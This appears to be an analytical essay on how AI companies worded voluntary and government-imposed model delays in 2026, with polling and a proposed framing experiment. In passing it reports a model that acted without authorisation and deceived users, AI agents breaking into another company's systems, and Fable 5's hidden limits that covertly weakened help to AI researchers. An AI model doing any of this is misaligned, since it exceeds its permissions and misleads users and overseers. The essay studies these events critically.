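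OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. Customers who might have had an upgrade in October got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the new model as one for "your hardest projects".

Two days after the Astra decision, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and offer it only to a restricted group. The headline of AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) does not specify the concerns. In late October, an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, published a score for Argon.

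Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Several journalists wrongly described this as a delayed release, including in the headlines *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly described it as a delay to training.

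The confusion is understandable, because Amodei also mentioned two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. It had also limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. But the model in the six-week delay did not yet exist, and no customer had a launch date for it. The delay still had weeks left in early December.

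Chosen delays were not rare by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models the week before it held back GPT-6.1, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Neither Jain nor Amodei sounded grudging. Altman came closest in 2025, but he was apologising to developers, not complaining about the tests. The autumn's examples show that these companies do not simply hate to wait, though this would have been harder to show a year earlier, when there were far fewer examples.

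### One statement in detail

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the six-week delay. The paragraph is short enough to analyse sentence by sentence using Entman's four functions of a frame, which are to define a problem, identify a cause, make a judgement and propose a remedy.

In the first sentence, Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next models "than we had at that time". The problem, as he defines it, is that the company's precautions had fallen behind the model it was about to train.

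The second sentence gives the remedy. Anthropic would spend at least six weeks, mainly on protecting the model's weights and on improving its alignment.

In the third sentence, he calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six months to a year. This sentence doesn't fit neatly into any of the four functions, but it probably belongs under judgement, because it indicates how much Anthropic is giving up and so how seriously readers should take it. By his figures, six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, less than half as long, and Anthropic could still train new models during that time.

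Amodei uses most of the last sentence, where a cause would normally go, to deny that an incident, or a credible worry about one, had prompted the delay. He says Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He may have been answering rumours. Nolan reported that over the preceding weekend people in the industry had been saying that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. The only cause Amodei gives is the company's own conscientiousness, so the same words both explain the delay and judge it favourably.

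The paragraph belongs to the risk-management frame because it presents a delay as time to reduce a danger. But Amodei describes the danger only in general terms, without saying who might steal the weights or what a badly aligned model might do.

### Four statements compared

The table below shows the same coding for three other statements: Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview, and Jain's remarks about GPT-6.1 Astra.

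| Statement | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June (ordered) | Anthropic must "abruptly disable" two models for all customers | A government order based on "a misunderstanding" | The order "does not adhere to those principles" of fair process | Restore access, and block models only through "a statutory process" |
| OpenAI, 26 June (requested) | The access process "keeps the best tools from users" | Officials asked for it: "At their request" | It should not become "the long-term default" | "a repeatable process for future model releases" |
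| OpenAI, 28 September (chosen), from the Associated Press | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | It had become more persistent, and acted without authorisation | "We have an extremely high bar" | Hold the model back, with no date given |
| Anthropic, 30 November (chosen), from StanislavKrym | Alignment and security are not good enough for the next model | No incident; the company raised its own requirements | "a higher standard of safety" | At least six weeks' work on both |

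Another reader could reasonably fill in several cells differently. "Misunderstanding" might count as a judgement, since it clears officials of bad faith. The problem in Anthropic's June statement could be the threat to every developer's launches, which the company also raised, rather than the loss to its own customers. "Didn't quite meet the bar" is both a definition of the problem and a judgement of the model. Reporters published only excerpts of Jain's remarks, so a full text might include a cause or a remedy that the table lacks.

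OpenAI's June post is the hardest of the four to code because, further down, the company also gave its own reason for "a phased release", which was uncertainty about how people might use the model. A reader who started from that passage would record uncertainty as the problem and the phased release as the remedy, making OpenAI's June row look much like its September row.

This awkward case is also the most useful evidence in the comparison. The other statements concern different models, months and dangers, any of which might explain a change of language. Here OpenAI described the same limited launch twice in one document. It listed the people who would go without the model, from ordinary users to cyber defenders, when it attributed the limits to the government, but it wrote about uncertainty and did not mention those people when it gave its own reasons. They would have had to wait just as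 long if OpenAI had run a phased release entirely by itself.

OpenAI could answer that its complaint was about officials controlling access, and that "phased release" covered more than the first two weeks. The first point is a fair reading of "this kind of government access process". But the answer doesn't explain why the company supported its complaint by citing a drawback that any limited launch would have.

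### Dangers, tests, costs and endings

In the four statements, companies were not consistently more specific about the danger when they chose a delay than when a government imposed one. Jain named two specific faults in GPT-6.1. Amodei, writing about a delay he had chosen, was much vaguer. The fullest account of an alleged danger is in Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which described the bypass as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic gave this detail to show that the danger was small.

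The June statements also gave more detail about test results than the later ones. That month, Anthropic cited thousands of hours of attempts to break its safeguards and a comparison with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reported on tests against two web browsers. In September, Jain gave the direction of two results, but the press reports include no figures. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that what OpenAI had released "does not tell us how likely this particular model was to cause harm". Amodei gave no test results in the paragraph on the November delay.

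So the companies offered more evidence when they were fighting a delay than when they were choosing one. This may be because a company fighting a delay has to persuade officials, whereas nobody can make it justify its own caution. The Commerce Department, which could act without persuading anyone, gave Anthropic no specific reason in June. In these few cases, the party that decided on the delay explained it least. The open-weight model is an exception, because OpenAI published its worst-case tests afterwards, and so is GPT-2.

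The clearest difference is in whom the companies described as affected by the delays. In June, Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption, and OpenAI wrote about the users who needed its best tools. In the autumn, the companies wrote about the effects on themselves. Amodei called Anthropic's release and deployment delays "costly" and judged the six weeks by their effect on the company's position in the race. In the remarks the Associated Press printed, Jain did not mention the people who would have to do without GPT-6.1.

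Some of this reflects real differences, since withdrawing Fable 5 interrupted customers' work and putting off a future model's training did not. But GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 are much more comparable. OpenAI had finished both models, had released neither to the public, and expected both to be clearly better than what its customers had. The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days. OpenAI itself chose never to release GPT-6.1, and that model's successor took 50 days to arrive. If a delay keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, the September delay did so for longer.

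OpenAI can reasonably reply that a model that deceives its users is not one of the best tools, which makes the September decision look sensible. But this also means that OpenAI weighed the users' loss against a danger in September, and had left the danger out of its complaint in June, when officials presumably thought they were weighing the same two things.

The companies were also less definite about what would end the delays they chose. During the imposed delays in June, OpenAI promised general availability "in the coming weeks", and Anthropic wanted access restored as soon as possible. OpenAI gave no date for GPT-6.1. Anthropic said its next pretraining run would start in January at the earliest, and later "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", but it did not publish the standard it would apply. In June it had asked for decisions that were transparent and "grounded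 in technical facts", so it would have had good reason to object if the Commerce Department had written that Fable 5 would stay offline until officials were satisfied.

Still, a company that restricts itself owes outsiders less of an explanation than a government that restricts someone else, because the company does not need a right of appeal against its own decision. The vagueness matters more to people who want to know whether the delay achieved anything, since they cannot tell in January whether Anthropic met its standard or lowered it.

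### Why the wording might differ

The most innocent explanation is that companies know more about their own reasons than about a government's. Jain had her colleagues' test results, while Anthropic had only a letter without details and could hardly have described the danger as officials saw it. This accounts well for the difference between those two statements, but not for Amodei's vagueness in November, when he knew his reasons. It also doesn't explain why users' losses were no longer mentioned, because OpenAI knew as much about its customers in September as it had in June.

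Another explanation is that a company earns credit for a delay it chooses. Amodei has been open about wanting this effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" push other developers to copy it. Amodei asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. This works only if people hear about the practice, so a delay Anthropic kept quiet would do little to influence its rivals.

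He has cited earlier delays for the same purpose. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he defended Anthropic's strategy in October partly by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months. Fable 5 was released only two months after Mythos was announced, so he was presumably counting from an earlier date. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. He thought this delay had "real commercial consequences" but had set the company's culture. Few executives would describe a delay ordered by the Commerce Department this way.

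Announcing the November delay did not frighten investors away that day. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when they closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45 on the day of the essay, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors were rewarding caution, because the encryption rumours were circulating at the same time and newly listed shares often swing widely.

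Choosing a delay also gave Anthropic a useful reply to its critics. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei may still have been sincere. On his theory, the reward makes other companies follow, so he would want the credit even if he cared only about safety.

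The desire for credit does explain why the companies changed whose losses they described. A company that wants recognition for a sacrifice will emphasise its own losses, while one that wants an order lifted will emphasise the harm to other people, because officials are more likely to respond to the needs of hospitals and security teams than to a company's lost sales.

Opinion in the industry also changed between June and the autumn, and events justified the change. In July, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

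At the end of that month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The letter was milder. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) suggested that the signatories may have worded it carefully because the administration had just spent two months restricting models, with few rules for how it did so. If so, the imposed delays affected how staff talked about slowing down in general.

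In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in prevention was not enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly. By this account, he changed his mind around the time the government had taken his own models offline. One reason he gave was that AI progress had accelerated since the summer.

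This shift in opinion probably explains much of the number and seriousness of the autumn delays. It also explains why Jain worried about a model exceeding its authority, which looked far more alarming after OpenAI's agents had entered another company's systems. But a shift over the summer cannot explain why OpenAI used two vocabularies for the same launch on 26 June. In July 2025, long before the shift, Altman and Clark were already describing a delay in terms of risk.

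Rivals slowing down together may also have helped, since a company that waits falls less far behind when its competitors wait too. OpenAI and Google held back their best models within three days of each other, and Anthropic followed in November. When Fable 5 went offline in June, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, so Anthropic's customers could switch to it. This explanation fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI complained even though Fable 5 was still offline when the GPT-5.6 preview began.

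A less flattering possibility is that the companies mind losing control of the decision more than they mind the wait or the procedure. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred this to limits on computing power because it would give developers a reason to build safer technology. He would not have asked for such a law if he wanted to keep all these decisions for himself. OpenAI's position is harder to separate from a wish for control. Altman joined the calls for a slowdown, but the legislative plan that OpenAI published in June would have let the government test a model without being able to stop it.

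### How outsiders received the autumn delays

Outsiders responded more favorably to delays that companies chose than to those the government imposed, and most of those who complained wanted more. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre it was "great news" that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short. Baronchelli found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

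Barez also thought such choices should not depend only on "the company's voluntary process", and wanted independent oversight. He warned that a fix may improve the model's score on the test that exposed a fault without removing the fault. That warning applies to GPT-6.1's successor, because OpenAI could have improved the results on its two evaluations without making the model more honest in situations they did not cover.

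Anthropic's announcement drew more suspicion, perhaps because outsiders could observe less. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether anyone could know that it wasn't "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training, in which case it would be presenting a normal part of the cycle as a safety pause. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause, given how publicly Amodei had announced it.

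Outside evaluators are a better safeguard than waiting for a whistleblower. Anthropic said it had given some of them, including the nonprofit METR, "employee-like access". They could presumably check what its computers were doing in December, if Anthropic let them publish the answer. The company's other steps are also harder to fake. In the same thread, RogerDearnaley pointed to the researchers it was moving from building models to safety work. Amodei said dozens had already moved and more than 100 were on the way, including several senior leaders. A company that meant to carry on as before would be unlikely to reassign that many people it needed.

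Others accepted that the delay was real but thought it much too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

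METR's findings give some support to the complaint about length. According to Ortutay, the group estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic lost six weeks of a year entirely, the remaining 46 weeks at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, and Anthropic was not stopping all its work. The delay was small compared with the speed-up that worried Amodei, though he was right that it was substantial compared with the gaps between competitors.

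Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended warnings about AI against the charge that they provoked the June restrictions, agreed with much of what Amodei wanted from legislators. But he thought the "top" in Anthropic's race to the top was still "woefully inadequate". He also doubted that outsiders could sort the company's decisions into noble and selfish ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes did the right thing despite the sacrifice and sometimes didn't. At other times, circumstances had forced its decision in ways that were not obvious, so some decisions that looked voluntary may not have been.

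Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, welcomed OpenAI's decision but was tired of the talk around it. "The more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see," he told the Science Media Centre. He wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been subject to such a limit in June, and only Anthropic had since asked for a law that could impose one again.

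## Whether the wording changes public trust in safety restrictions

OpenAI complained about the June delay on behalf of the users who had to wait, and explained the September one by the model's own faults. Such differences matter outside the industry only if they change what other people believe about safety limits. Anyone who thinks they do is making a causal claim with several steps:

1. Company staff describe a delay as an obstacle, a badly run procedure or a precaution.
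2. The press passes the description on to people who never read company posts.
3. Those people form a different view of the restriction than they would have formed from another description.
4. That view affects whether they support the next restriction.

Staff statements are evidence of how staff describe delays. To show that the press repeats a description, researchers would have to collect a large sample of news reports and count which sentences journalists quoted. To show that the description changes readers' views, they would have to randomly assign people to read different versions. Otherwise they would be comparing people who follow AI companies closely with people who don't. To show that the change lasts until the next restriction, they would have to ask the same people later about a different model.

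Even a real loss of public support might not change policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, argues that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues few voters care much about. If so, a modest fall in trust would have little effect on US policy until delays to AI models became a prominent issue.

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. It asked about the dispute between Anthropic and the government: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

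If Anthropic's wording had moved opinion by five points among the 44 percent who gave an answer, and had not affected anyone else, the national average would have moved by 2.2 points, which is less than the survey's margin of error of 2.8 points.

### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a company's description of an imposed delay changes trust in safety restrictions. Experiments on related questions show that short messages can change people's views of AI, but none varied how a company described a delay.

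In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A company that lists the benefits a delay postpones might have a similar effect, since it also tells people what AI is good for. But the messages in the experiment were about energy and the environment, not restrictions.

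Information about safeguards can matter a great deal. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers asked AI scientists and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company whose largest model they believed to have experiences of its own. Respondents rated their support for the project from −2 to 2. One group read that the project had safeguards, another that it had none, and a control group read neither. The difference between the groups was highly significant, with F(2, 1178) = 81.42. This figure can be turned into a share of the variation in support:

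(2 × 81.42) / (2 × 81.42 + 1178) = 0.12

By this measure, what people read about safeguards accounted for about 12 percent of the variation, a large effect for a short text. Whether they were scientists or members of the public accounted for about 1 percent. However, the groups read different facts about a hypothetical project, while the claim about delays is about different descriptions of the same event.

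In experiments on a range of issues, Amy Lerman, a political scientist at Berkeley, found that people consistently judged a social problem differently when the same figures were presented in negative rather than positive terms. Her results, like Kahneman and Tversky's, apply only loosely to companies, because companies usually change the facts they present as well as the wording.

Verasight's June survey included a small experiment on how wording affects support for an AI policy. Half of the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and the others read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it. Adjusted for the survey's weighting, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gap runs from about zero to 10 points. Among Republicans, support was 11 points lower with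 his name, at 48 percent instead of 59, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Changing who speaks may therefore matter as much as changing what they say, at least to people who already have a view of the speaker.

People new to a subject may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They fit the idea that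 wording matters most to people who know least about AI, who are also the least likely to come across a company's statement.

One experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, was under way during the June shutdown. According to its registry entry, it ran from 16 to 27 June and randomly assigned people to one of three videos. Its outcomes include an index of support for AI regulation, but most of the others concern jobs, incomes and redistribution, so it appears to be a study of AI's economic effects.

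### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Many Americans worried about the pace of AI both before and after the June delays. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Between these two polls, Pew repeated an older question about whether the spread of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, and published the results in August (Pew Research Center, 2026).

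| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17 to 23 February | The pace of AI | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Verasight, 18 and 19 June, 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say in safety disputes | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Pew, 22 to 28 June | Feelings about AI in daily life | More concerned 52%, equally concerned and excited 37%, more excited 9% |
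| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September, 2,140 adults | The pace of AI | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

In the AP-NORC poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. Ten days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

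These answers show support for caution in general, but not that people think holding back a finished model for two weeks makes anybody safer. Verasight asked a more relevant question, about letting the federal government block the release of an AI system, and 81 percent were in favour. But the question specified a system "found to pose a risk", and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable 5 posed a serious risk, so a person could support that power and still think the June order was a mistake.

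These pollsters also didn't ask whether people believe a developer who says its own model is dangerous. The closest questions were about motives. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed, 9 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, 43 percent thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves, and 15 percent thought both motives mattered equally. In May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. 78 percent agreed that the companies wanted to give themselves more power, but 71 percent also agreed that the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so many respondents evidently believed both.

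Trust in AI companies was already low before Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June. That day, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, whom YouGov had interviewed the previous November and December. Fifteen percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 20 percent trusted the federal government and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

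It is unclear how distrust of companies affects support for restrictions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses American survey data from 2023, found that people with less trust in AI companies were more supportive of regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in technology firms. If the older finding still holds, a distrusted company that complains about a delay could make the delay more popular. Similarly, someone who believes that talk of danger is publicity might want more government control of AI companies.

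### Before and after June

The best evidence on whether opinion changed over the summer is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that asked about 1,300 Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center ran the survey between 17 February and 20 March and again between 16 June and 19 July, a period that covers most of both imposed delays. It interviewed 1,241 people both times.

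| Answer | February to March | June to July | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little regulation so far | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Too much regulation so far | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| Against building data centers locally | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The survey could detect a large change in opinion, since it recorded a sharp rise in opposition to local data centers, but it found no clear change in views on regulation. Even among people who used AI many times a month or almost daily, who were the most likely to miss Fable 5, only 6 percent thought the government had done too much, compared with 5 percent in the spring. The obstacle frame had evidently not caused a large backlash against regulation by mid-July.

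A smaller effect could still exist. The question also measures two things at once. Someone who approved of the June order might switch from "too little" to "about right" because the government had finally acted, while someone else might do so because the order had gone far enough. Neither switch would show whether the person trusted the restriction.

Polls of this kind cannot isolate the effect of wording, however large the sample, because no comparison group saw Anthropic welcome the order. Other news over the same period could also have affected trust. By September, it included break-ins by AI models and calls from the companies' own leaders to slow down. Comparing people who had read Anthropic's statement with those who had not would not solve this, because the readers were not chosen at random.

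Comparisons between pollsters are even less reliable. In February, 63 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in September, 64 percent of AP-NORC's did. But another 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the answers AP-NORC reported account for nearly everyone it polled. Excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises its figure to 75 percent, and the two polls then seem to show a fall of 11 points instead of almost no change.

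The answer options in a poll can affect the results more than most events do. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that support for banning local data centers fell 19 points, from 57 to 38 percent, when respondents could choose safety standards as an alternative.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Three days before the government's order, Anthropic had trouble with one of its own restrictions. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When they blocked a request, the user saw a notice and got an answer from Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. Anthropic had decided not to show a notice for another kind of request.

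Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Fable 5's 319-page system card, in which Anthropic said the model would give less effective help to people working on frontier language models, for instance on the systems used to train them. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

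Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but in a place where few customers would look, and a researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer would not have known it. AI researchers were protesting within hours of the launch on 9 June. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, thought it greatly strengthened "the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior". The next day, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

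Anthropic explained, in a passage Willison also reproduced, that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so engineers need time to make it robust. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and interfere with fewer harmless requests, which had let the company launch sooner. A spokesperson warned that making the safeguard visible might lead to more false alarms while the company improved it.

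The episode is close to a natural comparison of visible and hidden limits, because Anthropic put both on the same model on the same day. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters could frustrate users but that Anthropic was "intellectually consistent" in having them. He called the hidden limit the damaging part. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, said publicly that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", a complaint about their accuracy rather than anyone's honesty.

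People disliked more than the secrecy, though. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, and an on-screen notice would not address that objection. The hidden limits also affected the people who were complaining, whereas the visible ones mostly affected other kinds of work. Finally, a few prominent researchers on social media are not a representative sample of the public.

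*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on a different subject, supports the idea that concealment itself damages trust. It tested how 1,500 people reacted to public health messages written by AI. When people learned of the AI's role at the start, they found the message less credible and retained 17 percent less of it, but they kept their confidence in the institution behind it. When they learned of it afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. Anthropic's critics also found out afterwards. To some extent, the same was true of readers who learned on 30 June that Fable 5 had once written code demonstrating a flaw, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June.

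### The vaccine pause of April 2021

The best measurements of how a sudden safety restriction affects public confidence come from medicine. On 13 April 2021, two American health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine after six reports of a rare and dangerous blood clot among recipients. They lifted the pause on 23 April. Critics feared the pause would put people off vaccines in general.

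In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) used online surveys to track opinion daily among 56,193 unvaccinated American adults. They counted people as hesitant if they did not intend to get a vaccine as soon as possible. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then stayed level afterwards. The first two rates did not differ statistically significantly, so there is no sign that the pause made the general trend worse.

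Some of that rise probably happened because willing people got vaccinated and left the unvaccinated group, not because people changed their minds. A rough calculation from the published figures that includes vaccinated people puts the hesitant share of all respondents at about 42 percent before the pause, 43 percent during it and 40 percent after it.

Latino, Asian and Native American respondents differed from the average. Their hesitancy had been falling before the pause, began to rise during it, and then levelled off.

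In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) surveyed two groups totaling 557 unvaccinated adults and showed them the government's web page about the pause of the Johnson & Johnson covid vaccine. In each group, nearly half said the pause had reduced their confidence in that vaccine's safety. About two-thirds reported no change in their confidence in covid vaccines generally, and about three-quarters reported no change in their intention to get one of the other brands. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and one group included only people who were neutral or negative about the vaccines.

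The web page had mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. When Mishra and Dexter asked people to guess the number, 69 percent of the more sceptical group and 47 percent of the other guessed 100 or more. AI companies and governments also often describe a danger without giving figures. Readers who learn only that a model has a "narrow" weakness, or that it "didn't quite meet the bar", may likewise imagine something much worse or much milder than what the testers found.

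If AI works the same way, an order against one model will damage confidence in that model much more than confidence in AI generally. Trust in the restriction is different from confidence in the model, and its nearest equivalent in the vaccine case is trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. Salmon and colleagues found that the pause had mixed effects on how people saw that system, depending on how much they already trusted the health authorities.

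Other differences are just as important. The health agencies, unlike the Commerce Department, announced a specific reason, and they finished their review in ten days. Two-thirds of respondents in one of the vaccine surveys had heard of the pause, a larger share than had an opinion on Fable 5. People were also deciding whether to get the vaccine themselves. Most importantly, neither study compared different ways of announcing the pause, so neither can show what effect different wording would have had.

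Researchers could sometimes do without an experiment if a restriction affected only some places. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared vaccination in European countries that paused that vaccine in March 2021 with vaccination in countries that did not. The shutdown of Fable 5 doesn't allow such a comparison because Anthropic turned the model off everywhere at once.

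### Calling a rule "red tape"

Opponents of a safety review often call it red tape, a term with a stricter meaning in public administration than in everyday speech. *Does Administrative Burden Influence Public Support for Government Programs* (2019) follows the usual definition of red tape as rules that do not advance a legitimate purpose, and contrasts it with administrative burden, which can serve a good one. By that definition, calling a test of an AI model red tape implies that the test is useless. A company that accepts the test but complains about the paperwork is describing an administrative burden.

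No experiment seems to have changed only this label and measured the effect on support for a rule. The closest evidence comes from experiments on arguments. *Measuring and Framing Support for Universal Basic Income* (Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin, 2022) found that arguments against a basic income moved Americans' support more than arguments in favour did. If safety rules are similar, a company that calls a delay an obstacle could reduce support more than a company that defends one could increase it. Support for many of these rules is already around 80 percent, so it also has more room to fall than to rise. However, a basic income gives people money, while a delay takes something away from them, so the balance could easily be different.

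Surveys that present the obstacle argument directly suggest that it has limited power. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet they favoured all five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was considering. Swartz reports a similar result from 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told these could mean losing America's lead to China.

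Neither result shows that the argument has no effect. Support might have been higher among people who had not heard it, and a drop of five or even ten points could still have left these majorities. The respondents were also judging rules in general, and had not just lost a tool they used every day at work.

### A study that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the causal claim with one invented news report. It would say that a fictional company has finished a new model, that testers have found a flaw which might help attackers, that hospitals and software firms are waiting for the model, and that its release is two weeks late. Every participant would read those same facts. Chance would assign each of them to one of five versions:

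- The government ordered the delay, and the company makes no comment.
- The government ordered the delay, and a company executive says, "Our customers need this model today, and officials are keeping it from them."
- The government ordered the delay, and the executive says, "Two weeks is a sensible time to find out how serious this flaw is."
- The government ordered the delay, and the executive says, "Officials may stop a model, but they should publish the rules they are using."
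- The company chose the delay, and the executive makes the same remark about two weeks being a sensible time.

The main test would compare the executive who complains about customers with the one who calls the two-week delay sensible. In both cases, the government ordered the delay. The final version would show whether people trust the same precaution more when the company chose it. A fictional company is preferable because many people already have opinions about OpenAI and Anthropic, but the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the story was invented.

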